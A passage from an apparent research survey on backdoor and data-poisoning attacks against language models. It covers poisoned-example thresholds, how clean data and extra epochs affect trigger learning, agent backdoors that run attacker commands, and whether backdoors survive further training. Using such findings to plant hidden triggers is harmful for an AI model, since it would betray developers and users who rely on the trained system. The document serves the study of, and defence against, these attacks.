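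| Poisoned share of the data | Runs | Runs that installed the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 18 | 0 |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 |

Success rises with the poisoned share, except for a dip at shares between 35% and 45%. They conclude from this dip that there is no steady trend, which is too strong, because only 17 runs fall in that range and the dip could easily be chance. Success should rise somewhat with the share even if only the count matters, since the runs with the highest shares also tended to have high counts. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, so this study is a weaker test of whether the required count stays constant as clean data grows.

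Near the boundary, how well the attack worked depended on the random seed. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples had attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so it was impossible to tell from the loss which runs had learned the backdoor. Four seeds per setting are too few to reliably estimate the probability of success for any particular number of poisoned examples.

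The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the behaviour depended on its trigger, because clean examples teach the model when not to show the behaviour. Of the 36 successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 produced the unauthorised command on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. With the smallest clean dataset, the typical model issued the command on 94% of ordinary requests.

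### The same kind of behaviour planted in pretraining

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a similar behaviour during pretraining. They pretrained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them on clean data to act as command-line agents. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt containing the trigger and counted a success if any attempt contained the command.

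In the 4-billion-parameter model, about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the corpus, gave a success rate of 20%. With 50,000 documents the rate was 0.8%, and with 2,500 it was 1.4%. The researchers ran each of the two smaller counts only once and attribute the reversed order to noise. Even with 32 attempts per prompt, 2,500 documents had almost no effect, although that is ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed.

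The number also depends on the trigger. With another trigger and a poison rate of 0.1%, the backdoor's average success rate was 92.7% in the model with 4 billion parameters, 51.9% in the one with 1.7 billion, and 13.1% in the one with 0.6 billion. All three models trained on the same amounts of clean and poisoned text, so in this setting the larger models either needed fewer examples to learn the behaviour or kept it better afterwards.

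These figures are consistent with the 250-document result because the two studies tested models at different stages. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining. Hu and colleagues measured theirs after several stages of clean fine-tuning, so their counts reflect how many examples it takes to plant a behaviour that survives that fine-tuning.

### An adapter backdoor that needed about 20 examples

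At the other extreme, Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a threshold of about 20 examples. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. Lelle trained adapters that made a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5, sort prompts into harmless ones and attempts to manipulate an AI system. The backdoor made it label a manipulation attempt as harmless when a certain phrase came first. The clean dataset had 546 examples, and Lelle tried every poison count from 15 to 24 with three seeds each:

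| Poisoned examples | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 31% |
| 17 | 39% |
| 19 | 56% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 22 | 69% |
| 23 | 92% |
| 24 | 94% |

In a separate series with a single seed, 10 examples had almost no effect, while with 25 the backdoor worked every time. From these results, Lelle infers that the backdoor becomes detectable at 15 examples, works about half the time at 19, and is reliable at 23. As in the agent study, results varied most between seeds in the middle of the transition.

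The threshold changed when Lelle varied the setup. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 58% success with 5 poisoned examples and near-complete success by 15. Llama 3.2 1B was less predictable. With 25 examples, two seeds gave high success rates, but the third reached only about 30%. On the original model, 25 examples gave 53% success when the adapter was half the usual size. Replacing the trigger with a longer phrase of common words lowered the average success rate at 25 examples from 100% to 79%.

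All these adapters used the same clean dataset, so the study cannot show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data was responsible. The model also trained on each poisoned example several times. Training ran for 200 steps with 16 examples per step, or 3,200 examples in total, which is between five and six epochs. The 23 poisoned examples therefore produced about 130 exposures in total.

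### Why the thresholds differ

The agent backdoor in *SilentCall* needed more than 30 times as many examples as the classifier backdoor. Both studies trained adapters with the same peak learning rate, so that doesn't explain the gap. Model size doesn't seem to explain it either, since *SilentCall* used the larger model, which should lower the requirement if anything. The gap also remains when counting exposures. *SilentCall* trained for two epochs, so its 750 examples came to 1,500 exposures, more than ten times as many exposures as the classifier needed.

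The behaviour itself is a more likely cause. The classifier only had to switch from one label to another, and it was already learning to use both. The agent had to write out an unfamiliar command in full, and only when the date triggered it. However, the studies also differed in the kind of trigger and the length of the examples, and no experiment has changed the behaviour alone. The evidence therefore supports comparing corpora of different sizes by poison count rather than poison rate, provided that the behaviour and training method stay the same. If either changes, the evidence does not support using 250, or any other number from these studies, as a safe limit.

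## Why does adding clean data weaken some memories and not backdoors?

Clean data probably weakens a learned response only where it trains the model to respond differently to similar text. It seldom does this for a backdoor, because the trigger rarely appears outside the poisoned examples. Fine-tuning experiments support this explanation, but nobody has tested it in pretraining, and differences between the studies may account for part of the contrast between backdoors and other memories.

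In pretraining runs for the Hubble models, Wei and colleagues found that a corpus five times as large weakened the memory of inserted texts. Souly and colleagues, also studying pretraining, found that 20 times as much clean data barely changed the number of poisoned documents a backdoor needed. In more recent fine-tuning experiments, clean data even made backdoors stronger.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

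*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes poisoned examples that do little or nothing alone but plant a backdoor when mixed with clean examples. The name refers to homeopathy, a pseudoscience in which dilution supposedly makes a remedy stronger.

Their main experiment used subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from text that has no visible connection to it. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only plain lists of integers, so the training data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users or for prompts with no name. A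 copy fine-tuned on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

They found the same pattern in three other settings. The percentages show how often the planted behaviour appeared with the trigger present.

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples alone | With matching clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in German | 0% (5,000 poisoned) | 72.0% (100,000 clean added) |
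| 19th-century persona | 8.1% (600 poisoned) | 71.9% (20,000 clean added) |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% (970 poisoned) | 15.7% (194 poisoned, 776 clean) |
| Reading other digits as 7 | 9.8% (500 poisoned) | 60.5% (9,000 clean added) |

For the persona, the poisoned examples paired the name Michael with outdated bird names from an 1838 book. The clean examples paired other people's names with bird names from the same book that are still in use. After training on both, the model tended to answer Michael's questions about money or technology as if it were living in the 19th century. No teacher model wrote these examples, so the effect does not depend on subliminal learning. The rates of persona answers are probably too high because another language model judged the answers leniently. When a person checked 220 answers that the judge had counted as showing the persona, only 55.5% showed a coherent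 one. The others often contained archaic fragments, which also appeared only for Michael.

The misaligned answers came from training on reward hacking, or gaming the stated measure of success instead of doing the task well. Each poisoned example included an inoculation prompt, an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model won't behave that way without it. With that prompt present, the model trained on the mixture gave harmful answers to unrelated questions more than twice as often as the model trained only on reward hacking. With an ordinary prompt, it gave them 4.5% of the time, about the same as before training. The increase to 15.7% is the smallest effect in the table, but it came with only a fifth as many poisoned examples.

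The last experiment used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The researchers tested the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never been poisoned. Every run had the same number of training steps, so adding clean digits reduced the number of times the network trained on each poisoned one from about 38 to about 8. The backdoor still became six times as effective.

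### Controls, and clean data that does not help

Adding clean data usually lengthens training, which could have strengthened the backdoor by itself. Clarke and colleagues checked this by training on the 5,000 poisoned number lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and the model still gave no German replies. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones produced German replies at most 4% of the time. When they removed the names from every example, German replies disappeared in all nine settings, including some where the rate had been above 90%. The backdoor therefore depended on something that set the poisoned prompts apart from the clean ones.

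The clean examples also had to resemble the poisoned ones:

- **German replies:** General instructions and answers, used in place of the clean number lists, left the rate at 0%.
- **Persona:** General instruction data had almost no effect.
- **Misaligned answers:** Mathematics problems gave a rate of 6.0%, slightly below the 6.7% without clean data. General instructions raised it to 9.7%, compared with 15.7% for clean answers to the same kinds of task as the poisoned examples.
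- **Digits:** More correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the rate from 9.8% to 6.2%.

Unrelated data did not fully cancel the effect of matching data. When the researchers replaced half of the clean number lists with general instructions, the rate of German replies fell from 33.6% to either 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers.

Even matching clean data could not make up for too few poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 gave 18% German replies at the end of training, and 1,500 gave 70%. Near the threshold, adding more clean data eventually weakened the backdoor. With 500 poisoned lists, the best rate in any run was 24% with 25,000 clean lists but only 2% with 200,000. The decline began roughly when the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. One poisoned example per batch cannot be a general limit, because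 the poisoned documents in the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues were much sparser.

### A regression that reproduces the effect

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression as a possible explanation. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model cannot separate their effects on the planted response. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the response, which is evidence that the response depends on the trigger.

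The following illustration is a simplified version of their regression with invented numbers. Let *a* be the part of the response that the fit credits to the task, and *b* the part it credits to the trigger. The fit chooses the values that minimize

n_p(1 − a − b)² + n_c·a² + λ_a·a² + λ_b·b²

The first term is the error on n_p poisoned examples, which contain both the task and the trigger and show the full response, counted as 1. The second is the error on n_c clean examples, which contain only the task and show no response. The last two terms are penalties for moving away from the original model. Tying the response to the trigger has the higher penalty because the trigger, a name, is a small part of the prompt, so the model has to change more.

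At the minimum, a small change in *a* or *b* no longer lowers the total, which requires

λ_b·b = (n_c + λ_a)·a = n_p(1 − a − b)

Solving for *b* gives

b = 1 / (1 + λ_b/n_p + λ_b/(n_c + λ_a))

Take 250 poisoned examples, λ_a = 10 and λ_b = 100:

| Clean examples | Task alone (*a*) | Trigger alone (*b*) | Both (*a* + *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.877 | 0.088 | 0.965 |
| 100 | 0.394 | 0.433 | 0.827 |
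| 1,000 | 0.066 | 0.667 | 0.733 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.709 | 0.716 |

Without clean data, the fit gives the task ten times as much credit as the trigger, because the penalty for crediting the task is a tenth as large. Each clean example increases the loss from crediting the task, so credit moves to the trigger. With unlimited clean data, *b* approaches n_p/(n_p + λ_b), or 250/350 = 0.714. This limit depends on the poison count, not the poison rate.

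The table also suggests why one study found that clean data strengthened a backdoor and the other found almost no effect. Clarke and colleagues asked ordinary questions that contained the trigger but not the training task, so they measured something like *b*, which rises steeply as the first clean examples are added. Souly and colleagues tested the trigger in the same kind of text as in training, which corresponds to *a* + *b*. Their pretraining runs also had very many clean documents, and in the illustration, going from 10,000 clean examples to an unlimited number changes *a* + *b* by only about 0.002. Their Llama fine-tuning data always included harmful questions without the trigger, answered with refusals, so even the smallest dataset contained matching clean data.

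The digit experiment illustrates all three columns. When trained without clean digits 0 to 4, the network read 83.5% of *unpatched* 0s to 4s as 7, which corresponds to a high *a*. It also read almost all patched 0s to 4s as 7, but few other patched digits. Adding the clean digits removed the error on unpatched images, but the network still read patched 0s to 4s as 7 and began to misread the other patched digits as 7 too.

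The researchers also looked for the predicted shift inside Qwen3-8B by measuring how far fine-tuning moved the network's internal activity in the direction that an instruction to speak German moves it. The instruction itself moved the activity 736 units. Fine-tuning on 100,000 poisoned lists alone moved it 100 units for prompts with the name Michael and 51 for prompts with other names, too little to change the model's replies. Fine-tuning on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists moved it 600 units for Michael and about 30 for other names. These results fit the regression, although the main comparison involved only two models.

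The regression fails elsewhere. It implies that no number of poisoned examples alone can raise *b* above 0.09, but a 4-billion-parameter model, Gemma 3, learned the German backdoor from 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. It also implies that increasing both kinds of data always strengthens the backdoor, but in another experiment, about 4,700 poisoned and 95,000 clean examples made the model misaligned 70% of the time, while 150,000 of each did so only 26% of the time. The German backdoor also did not form at all with a simpler optimizer, which the regression cannot explain because it has no variable for the optimizer.

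### When the poison rate matters again

The constant count in the illustration depends on keeping the penalties fixed as the dataset grows. Suppose instead that they grow in proportion to the total number of examples, *N*, so that λ_b = μN for some constant μ. The limit for large amounts of clean data then becomes approximately

b ≈ n_p/(n_p + μN) = π/(π + μ)

where π = n_p/N is the poison rate (the approximation holds when μ is small). With 250 poisoned and 10,000 clean examples, let the penalties again be 10 and 100, so *b* is 0.71. If the whole dataset becomes ten times as large but still has 250 poisoned examples, the penalties rise to 100 and 1,000 and *b* falls to 0.20. Getting back to 0.71 takes 2,500 poisoned examples, ten times as many as before.

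*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyses classifiers with this second kind of penalty. Its objective averages the error over all examples and adds a fixed penalty, which is equivalent to summing the errors and multiplying the penalty by the number of examples. The amount of poison therefore enters the formulas as a fraction of the data. Language model training has no exact counterpart to either penalty, but weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, and any forgetting caused by later text both resemble the growing one. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant, which suggests that such effects on their backdoors were weak over the range they tested.

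*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, examines how strong a trigger must be to work when a fraction π of one class of examples is poisoned. Strength, α, is how far the trigger shifts an input, such as how visible a mark is on a photograph. The paper compares a classifier that uses a fixed set of features, or properties of the input, with one that can learn a new feature for detecting the trigger.

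With fixed features, the poisoned examples tilt the boundary between the classes by an amount proportional to π × α, where π is the poisoned fraction and α is the trigger's strength. A triggered test input lies a distance α along the same direction, so the push towards the wrong class is proportional to π × α². To keep that push constant as π falls, α must grow as π^(−1/2). With feature learning, the classifier also has a term that depends on α². Training gives this term a weight proportional to π × α², so its effect on a triggered input is proportional to π × α⁴, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). If the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times as strong without feature learning but only about 3.2 times as strong with it.

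Simulations based on three image datasets and on synthetic data closely matched both exponents. In these simulations, between 1% and 36% of the data was poisoned, thousands of times the lowest fraction in the pretraining runs.

This result depends on the fraction of poisoned examples, π, although the paper presents it as a mechanism for the constant poison count. If the trigger's strength stays the same, π must also stay the same to keep π × α⁴ constant, so a corpus 20 times as large needs 20 times as many poisoned examples. Keeping the count constant in that larger corpus would require a trigger about 2.1 times as strong, but Souly and colleagues did not strengthen their trigger for larger corpora. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so the number of poisoned examples does not appear in it. It gives a reason why networks that learn features are easier to backdoor at low poison rates,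 but it does not explain why the required count would stay constant.

*General damage to a model.* The poison rate matters more clearly when the outcome is a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pretrained small language models with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

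increase ≈ C × (poison rate)^*a*

Here *a* is an exponent, unrelated to the *a* in the regression. If the damage depended smoothly on the poison rate, *a* would normally be 2, so halving the rate would cut the damage to a quarter. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training. Halder and colleagues show that such exponents can arise when rare, extreme examples contain much of the useful information. In their solvable model, the exponent also depends on how much data there is relative to the number of dimensions. For one distribution of rare examples, it is 1.5 when data is abundant and about 0.67 when data and dimensions grow together. Cutting the poison rate to a tenth of its original value would then leave about 3% of the damage in the first case and 22% in the second.

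Clean data directly opposes this outcome, since every clean document trains the model on the kind of text used in the test. However, the researchers compared poison rates at matched amounts of training, so higher rates also meant more poisoned text. The experiments show that the damage grows with the amount of poison, but they do not fully separate the effect of the poison rate from the effect of the number of poisoned documents.

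### Does clean data leave the trigger alone?

The explanation based on the trigger's rarity has the most experimental support. In a further experiment by Clarke and colleagues, training a model on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice made 19% to 25% of its answers misaligned. Adding 30,000 general instruction examples reduced this to between 3% and 6%, about the level of the original model. But when the poisoned examples carried a trigger, 49% to 54% of answers to triggered prompts were misaligned even with the same clean data. The number of poisoned examples was also the same, so the trigger must have made the difference.

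Each setting had only two runs, and the trigger was an instruction to be malicious, which could have encouraged misaligned answers by itself. But a meaningless tag also produced misaligned answers, at rates of 39% to 44% with 6,000 poisoned examples. In this experiment the poisoned examples were harmful even without clean data, so the clean data mainly confined the behaviour to the trigger.

Rarity alone cannot explain the Hubble result, though. Wei and colleagues removed web documents that matched their inserted texts, so those passages were also absent from the rest of the corpus. A plausible difference is that the passages are ordinary English. Their words and phrases appear throughout the corpus with other continuations, and training on these can overwrite what the model learned from a particular passage. An unusual trigger shares much less with other text. No experiment has tested this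 explanation by varying how often the trigger, or something like it, appears in clean pretraining data.

### Do the poisoned examples work together?

Another proposal is that poisoned examples reinforce one another because they all train the model to follow the same rule. If 250 documents share only the link between trigger and response, their effects on that link add up while their other effects tend to cancel. A set of 250 unrelated passages has no shared rule to reinforce.

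This conjecture doesn't fully explain the difference, because the inserted Hubble texts were also repeated, and 256 copies of one passage reinforce each other at least as consistently as 250 poisoned documents do. Backdoors may also persist because the model has less to learn: producing gibberish after a trigger requires one crude association, while reciting a passage requires dozens of correct tokens in order. Yet dilution also weakened memorization on Hubble measures that did not require recitation, such as the loss on inserted passages. None of these studies compared learning a rule with memorizing a passage in the same corpora and at the same number of exposures.

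### How much do the experiments differ?

Some of the contrast may come from measuring at different points on the learning curve. Dilution is easiest to detect when a model has partly learned something. In the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama fine-tuning runs, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples lowers the predicted attack success rate from 61% to 49% with 20 poisoned examples, but only from 85% to 84% with 40. A similar formula for the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor that makes the model switch to German implies that about five more poisoned examples offset the same hundredfold increase in data.

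In Hubble, dilution appeared mostly in texts with fewer copies. Texts with 256 copies had near-perfect scores on the membership test even in the larger corpus, so the test could not show dilution. But a ceiling on scores cannot fully explain why adding clean data doesn't weaken backdoors, because in the smaller models of Souly and colleagues, the amount of clean data made little difference even to when the backdoor began to work.

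The gaps between exposures also differed greatly. In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, the average gap ranged from 24 million tokens in the smallest corpus to about 1 billion in the largest. A Hubble text with 16 copies appeared about once every 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and once every 31 billion in the larger one. If a memory fades completely after a certain interval, as Chang and colleagues proposed for facts, the poisoned documents may always have been close enough together for their effects to accumulate, while many Hubble texts were not. In that case, a backdoor would also need more examples in a sufficiently large corpus. Souly and colleagues found no sign of this with gaps of up to 1 billion tokens, but the runs with the longest gaps also used larger models, which forget more slowly.

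## Can more epochs make up for fewer poisoned examples?

In fine-tuning, extra epochs can partly make up for having fewer poisoned examples, but they do not reliably substitute for additional distinct examples. It is unknown whether the same holds in pretraining. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, and it failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250, each appearing once. No known study has tested whether ten passes over 25 such documents would work as well as one pass over 250.

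A fair test would train two models on the same clean text for the same number of steps and change only the poisoned documents. One model would get 250 different poisoned documents and the other would get 25 that each appear ten times, so both would have 250 poisoned exposures.

Souly and colleagues guess that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. If only that number matters, repeating a document should work as well as adding a new one, since 25 documents over ten epochs give about 250 poisoned steps, the same as 250 documents seen once. But if training has to include the trigger in many different contexts, repeated documents should work less well.

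### A backdoor that strengthened and then faded

In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked a backdoor epoch by epoch. They fine-tuned three models to write short descriptions of Java functions. The backdoor was meant to make a model give a fixed false description whenever a trigger appeared in the code. The training set had 10,000 functions, so poison rates of 0.05% and 0.1% meant only 5 and 10 poisoned examples. They tested the models on functions outside the training set.

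With either five or ten poisoned examples, the attack success rate was lower in epochs 1 to 3 than in epochs 4 to 10. With five, the rate for two of the models, CodeT5 and PLBART, averaged less than 0.01% in the first three epochs and then rose considerably. With ten, it mostly levelled off soon after epoch 4, or about 40 exposures to poisoned examples. At a poison rate of 5%, which is 500 examples, it passed 99% in the first epoch, so further epochs could add almost nothing. A single poisoned example had no effect even after ten epochs.

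More epochs did not always help. With five poisoned examples and one kind of trigger, the attack's success rate on the third model, CodeT5+, fell from over 90% at epoch 4 to about 25% at epoch 10. The success rate on CodeT5 also fell between epochs 7 and 10 with another kind of trigger. Wang and colleagues think the models had begun to memorize the poisoned examples whole, and so failed to recognize the trigger in unfamiliar code.

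That is plausible, but a falling success rate on new functions doesn't prove it, because the link between trigger and description might have weakened instead. Testing the models on the five poisoned examples would help to distinguish the two explanations, since a model that had memorized them would still give the false description and one that had lost the link altogether would not.

The number of poisoned steps alone does not explain these results. With ten poisoned examples, raising the batch size from 1 to 32 cut average success from over 80% to under 5%. Ten examples among 10,000 rarely fall in the same batch of 32, so the models still took nearly 100 poisoned steps over ten epochs. But each of those steps averaged one poisoned example with 31 clean ones. Training also had far fewer steps overall, and PLBART could no longer do the ordinary task well.

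Clarke and colleagues found that batch size had the opposite effect on their German backdoor. With 500 poisoned examples, the backdoor appeared in some runs with batches of 128 or 256 but in none with batches of 16, 32 or 64, even though smaller batches gave the model more training steps that included poisoned examples.

### Ten triggered prompts over 16 epochs

A late jump in success appears in a different kind of fine-tuning, on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers to prompts and a teacher model gives feedback on the student's choice of tokens. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) used teachers that refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They trained clean students on 1,000 ordinary prompts plus a small number that contained the trigger, then tested them on harmful requests from other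 datasets.

The table gives the attack success rate for a teacher with 3 billion parameters and students of two sizes.

| Student's parameters | Triggered prompts | Epoch 8 | Epoch 12 | Epoch 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 10 | 2.4% | 44.7% | about 67% |
| 1.5 billion | 10 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 30 | 0.8% | 18.8% | 80.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 50 | 20.1% | 91.3% | 96.1% |

With ten triggered prompts, the larger student showed almost no sign of the backdoor at epoch 8 but had clearly learned it by epoch 16. When teacher and student both had 7 billion parameters, the backdoor's effect reached 27%, with most of the rise in the last two epochs. Ten prompts had no noticeable effect in either pair where the teacher was larger than the student.

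Those failures do not show that ten prompts could never be enough, because ten prompts over 16 epochs gave only 160 exposures. The 1.5-billion-parameter student had not learned the backdoor even after 30 prompts over 8 epochs (240 exposures). For this student, success roughly followed the total number of exposures. Training on 30 prompts over 12 epochs (360 exposures) gave a success rate of 18.8%, and 50 prompts over 8 epochs (400 exposures) gave 20.1%.

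The number of exposures was a poorer guide for the 3-billion-parameter student. Ten prompts over 12 epochs and 30 prompts over 4 epochs both give 120 exposures, but the success rate was 44.7% with ten prompts and 2.2% with 30, probably because the ten-prompt run also had about three times as much training. Luo and colleagues measured how often this student's most probable token matched the teacher's on triggered prompts. With ten triggered prompts, agreement rose slowly until epoch 8 and then faster, along with the success rate. They suggest that early in training, the teacher's preferred tokens are rarely among the student's likely ones, so the student gets little direct feedback on them. A low success rate at that stage may therefore only mean that training has been too short.

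The experiment also gives repetition an advantage it lacks in ordinary fine-tuning, where the poisoned response is the same every time. Here the student writes a new answer to each prompt in every epoch, so ten prompts produce many more than ten distinct training texts.

### Equal exposures, with and without repetition

Pretraining studies have not compared using more poisoned examples with repeating fewer of them for more epochs, and Clarke and colleagues came closest to that comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B for one epoch on 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean number lists, and it answered triggered prompts in German 84.0% of the time. When they trained it for ten epochs on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, two separate sets of three runs averaged 72.0% and 76.7%. Both methods used 50,000 poisoned exposures and about 8,200 gradient steps.

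Repeated examples were therefore nearly as good as new ones, but even the smaller set had 5,000 distinct poisoned lists, ten times the minimum of about 500 for this backdoor. The result shows that repetition can replace additional variety when there is already plenty. It is little evidence of what repetition would do for a set too small to work in a single pass, as 25 documents would be in the pretraining case.

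Without clean data, repetition was a much worse substitute for distinct poisoned examples. Gemma 3 gave no German replies at any point in three runs that trained for 50 epochs on 15,000 poisoned lists. When it trained for 10 epochs on 75,000 poisoned lists, the highest rate of German replies in each run averaged 52%. Both setups had 750,000 exposures and the same number of steps, and the only planned difference was the number of distinct examples. The comparison with clean data used a different model, so clean data may not be the only reason the results differ.

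### Learning the rule or memorizing the examples

Repeating a poisoned example can teach a model the rule linking the trigger to the behaviour, or only that the behaviour follows that particular text. Both lower the loss on the example, so the training loss does not show which one the model learned.

Models can learn rules much more easily than random changes. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, trained models with 0.4 to 9.6 million parameters on number sequences or Wikipedia text, after adding backdoors or noise to a small part of the data. Backdoored sequences repeated a single token after a trigger. Noisy sequences had small random changes at random positions. The models memorized 100% of the backdoors within five epochs but memorized the noisy sequences only gradually. In one comparison, a four-layer model trained on multiplication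 sequences had memorized 99.5% of the backdoored sequences and 35% of the noisy ones.

Each noisy sequence has its own arbitrary changes, so learning one doesn't help with the next, while all the backdoored sequences follow one simple rule. For the number sequences, the researchers tested the backdoor on examples held out of training, so what they call memorization there is success at applying the rule. Five epochs can still involve many exposures, however. The language models trained on 100 copies of the backdoored data, so by epoch 5 they had trained on each text 500 times.

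*Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoors as memorization of an element, such as a word, phrase, sentence structure or style, instead of a whole text. It defines a classifier as having memorized a trigger with strength β if adding the trigger to any text that lacks it produces the attacker's label with probability at least β. Copies of a text make a model memorize that text, but an element has to recur across different texts. The paper proves that an upper limit on the backdoor's error on unseen texts falls as the share of training texts containing the trigger rises, and its experiments on text classifiers were consistent with this.

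This account explains why a model can learn a trigger without memorizing any of the texts that contain it. It does not show how much extra epochs help, because the share of texts with the trigger is the same in every epoch. Adding an exact copy of a poisoned text also raises that share as much as adding a different one.

A variant of the regression that illustrated the effect of clean data, again with invented numbers, shows why variety favours the rule. As before, *b* is the part of the response that the fit credits to the trigger, which all the poisoned examples share. Let *c* be the part that it credits to the rest of an example's text, which is unique to that example. With *m* distinct examples and *r* passes over each, the fit minimizes

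r·m·(1 − b − c)² + λ·b² + λ·m·c²/k

The terms are again the error on the poisoned examples and the penalties for changing the model. The constant *k* measures how much easier it is to credit an example's own text than the trigger. It may be well above 1, because the text offers many more words to associate with the response. The solution is

b = m·r / (λ + r·(m + k))

c = k·r / (λ + r·(m + k))

The response to a training example is *b* + *c*, but when the trigger appears in new text, only *b* remains. With λ = 100 and *k* = 20, the results are:

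| Distinct examples | Passes | Response to training examples (*b* + *c*) | Response to the trigger in new text (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 250 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Ten passes over 25 examples more than double the response in new text, but one pass over 250 examples raises it further. The model trained for ten passes still fits its training examples better, because repetition also strengthens the link between the response and each example's own wording. More passes bring *b* closer to a ceiling of *m*/(*m* + *k*), which rises with the number of distinct examples, from 0.56 for 25 to 0.93 for 250.

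How much this matters depends on *k*. If *k* were 1, ten passes over 25 examples would give 0.69 and one pass over 250 would give 0.71, so repeating examples would work almost as well as adding new ones. Nobody has measured anything like *k* for a pretraining backdoor. The calculation also cannot reproduce the decline in CodeT5+, since *b* never falls as the number of passes grows. Such a decline might happen because, once a model fits its few poisoned examples almost perfectly, they barely change its parameters, while the rest of the training data continues to change them.

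### Clean results after only a few epochs

Finding no planted behaviour after briefly fine-tuning a model on a dataset does not show that the dataset is safe for longer training. In the distillation experiments, testing with the trigger at epoch 8 would have shown a 2.4% success rate for the ten-prompt backdoor, and the data stayed the same through epoch 16. Testing without the trigger would not have revealed the backdoor at any stage, because the students still refused nearly all harmful requests that lacked it.

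A developer who chooses the number of epochs by test accuracy may also strengthen a backdoor. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoned data for models that write out their reasoning, reports that both attack success and accuracy on standard tests rose with more epochs.

Countermeasures can also look better after one epoch than after several. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a penalty on changes in selected internal features, meant to stop fine-tuning on narrow data from making a model broadly misaligned. The penalty worked in the standard one-epoch runs, but misalignment eventually returned in longer runs. The longer runs also used a constant learning rate instead of one that fell to zero, so the extra training may not be the only cause. This misalignment had no planted trigger, so the result is only indirect evidence about backdoors.

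A low attack success rate after many epochs does not show that a shorter run would be safe. With CodeT5+, the success rate peaked at over 90% at epoch 4 and was about 25% at epoch 10, so a test at epoch 10 alone would have missed the peak. Tests of a dataset are therefore most informative when they use the training length planned for the real model and include versions saved along the way.

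## Do planted behaviours survive later clean training?

Some planted behaviours survive clean training almost intact, while others nearly disappear. How well a behaviour works just after poisoning is a poor predictor of whether it will last. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could install a gibberish backdoor, but they did not test whether it would survive the realistic further training that turns a model into an assistant.

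After clean training, larger models showed more of the planted behaviour than smaller ones in one 2026 study of pretraining poison, but less in another.

### Equal success, unequal survival

Souly and colleagues studied whether a backdoor survives continued pretraining, using the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and the backdoor that switches it from English to German. They installed the backdoor in three runs that differed in how the poisoned examples were spread across batches. Once the attack success rate had levelled off near 100%, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

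The backdoors' success rates fell in all three runs, but at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so the early decline did not predict the later result. With only three runs, the researchers drew no conclusions about what determines how fast a backdoor weakens.

In another run, the model trained on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its original schedule and then finished the schedule with 995 clean steps. The success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, quickly at first and then more slowly, much as forgetting of ordinary facts does. Just after poisoning, the model also sometimes switched to German after strings that only resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly corrected this, but part of the backdoor remained.

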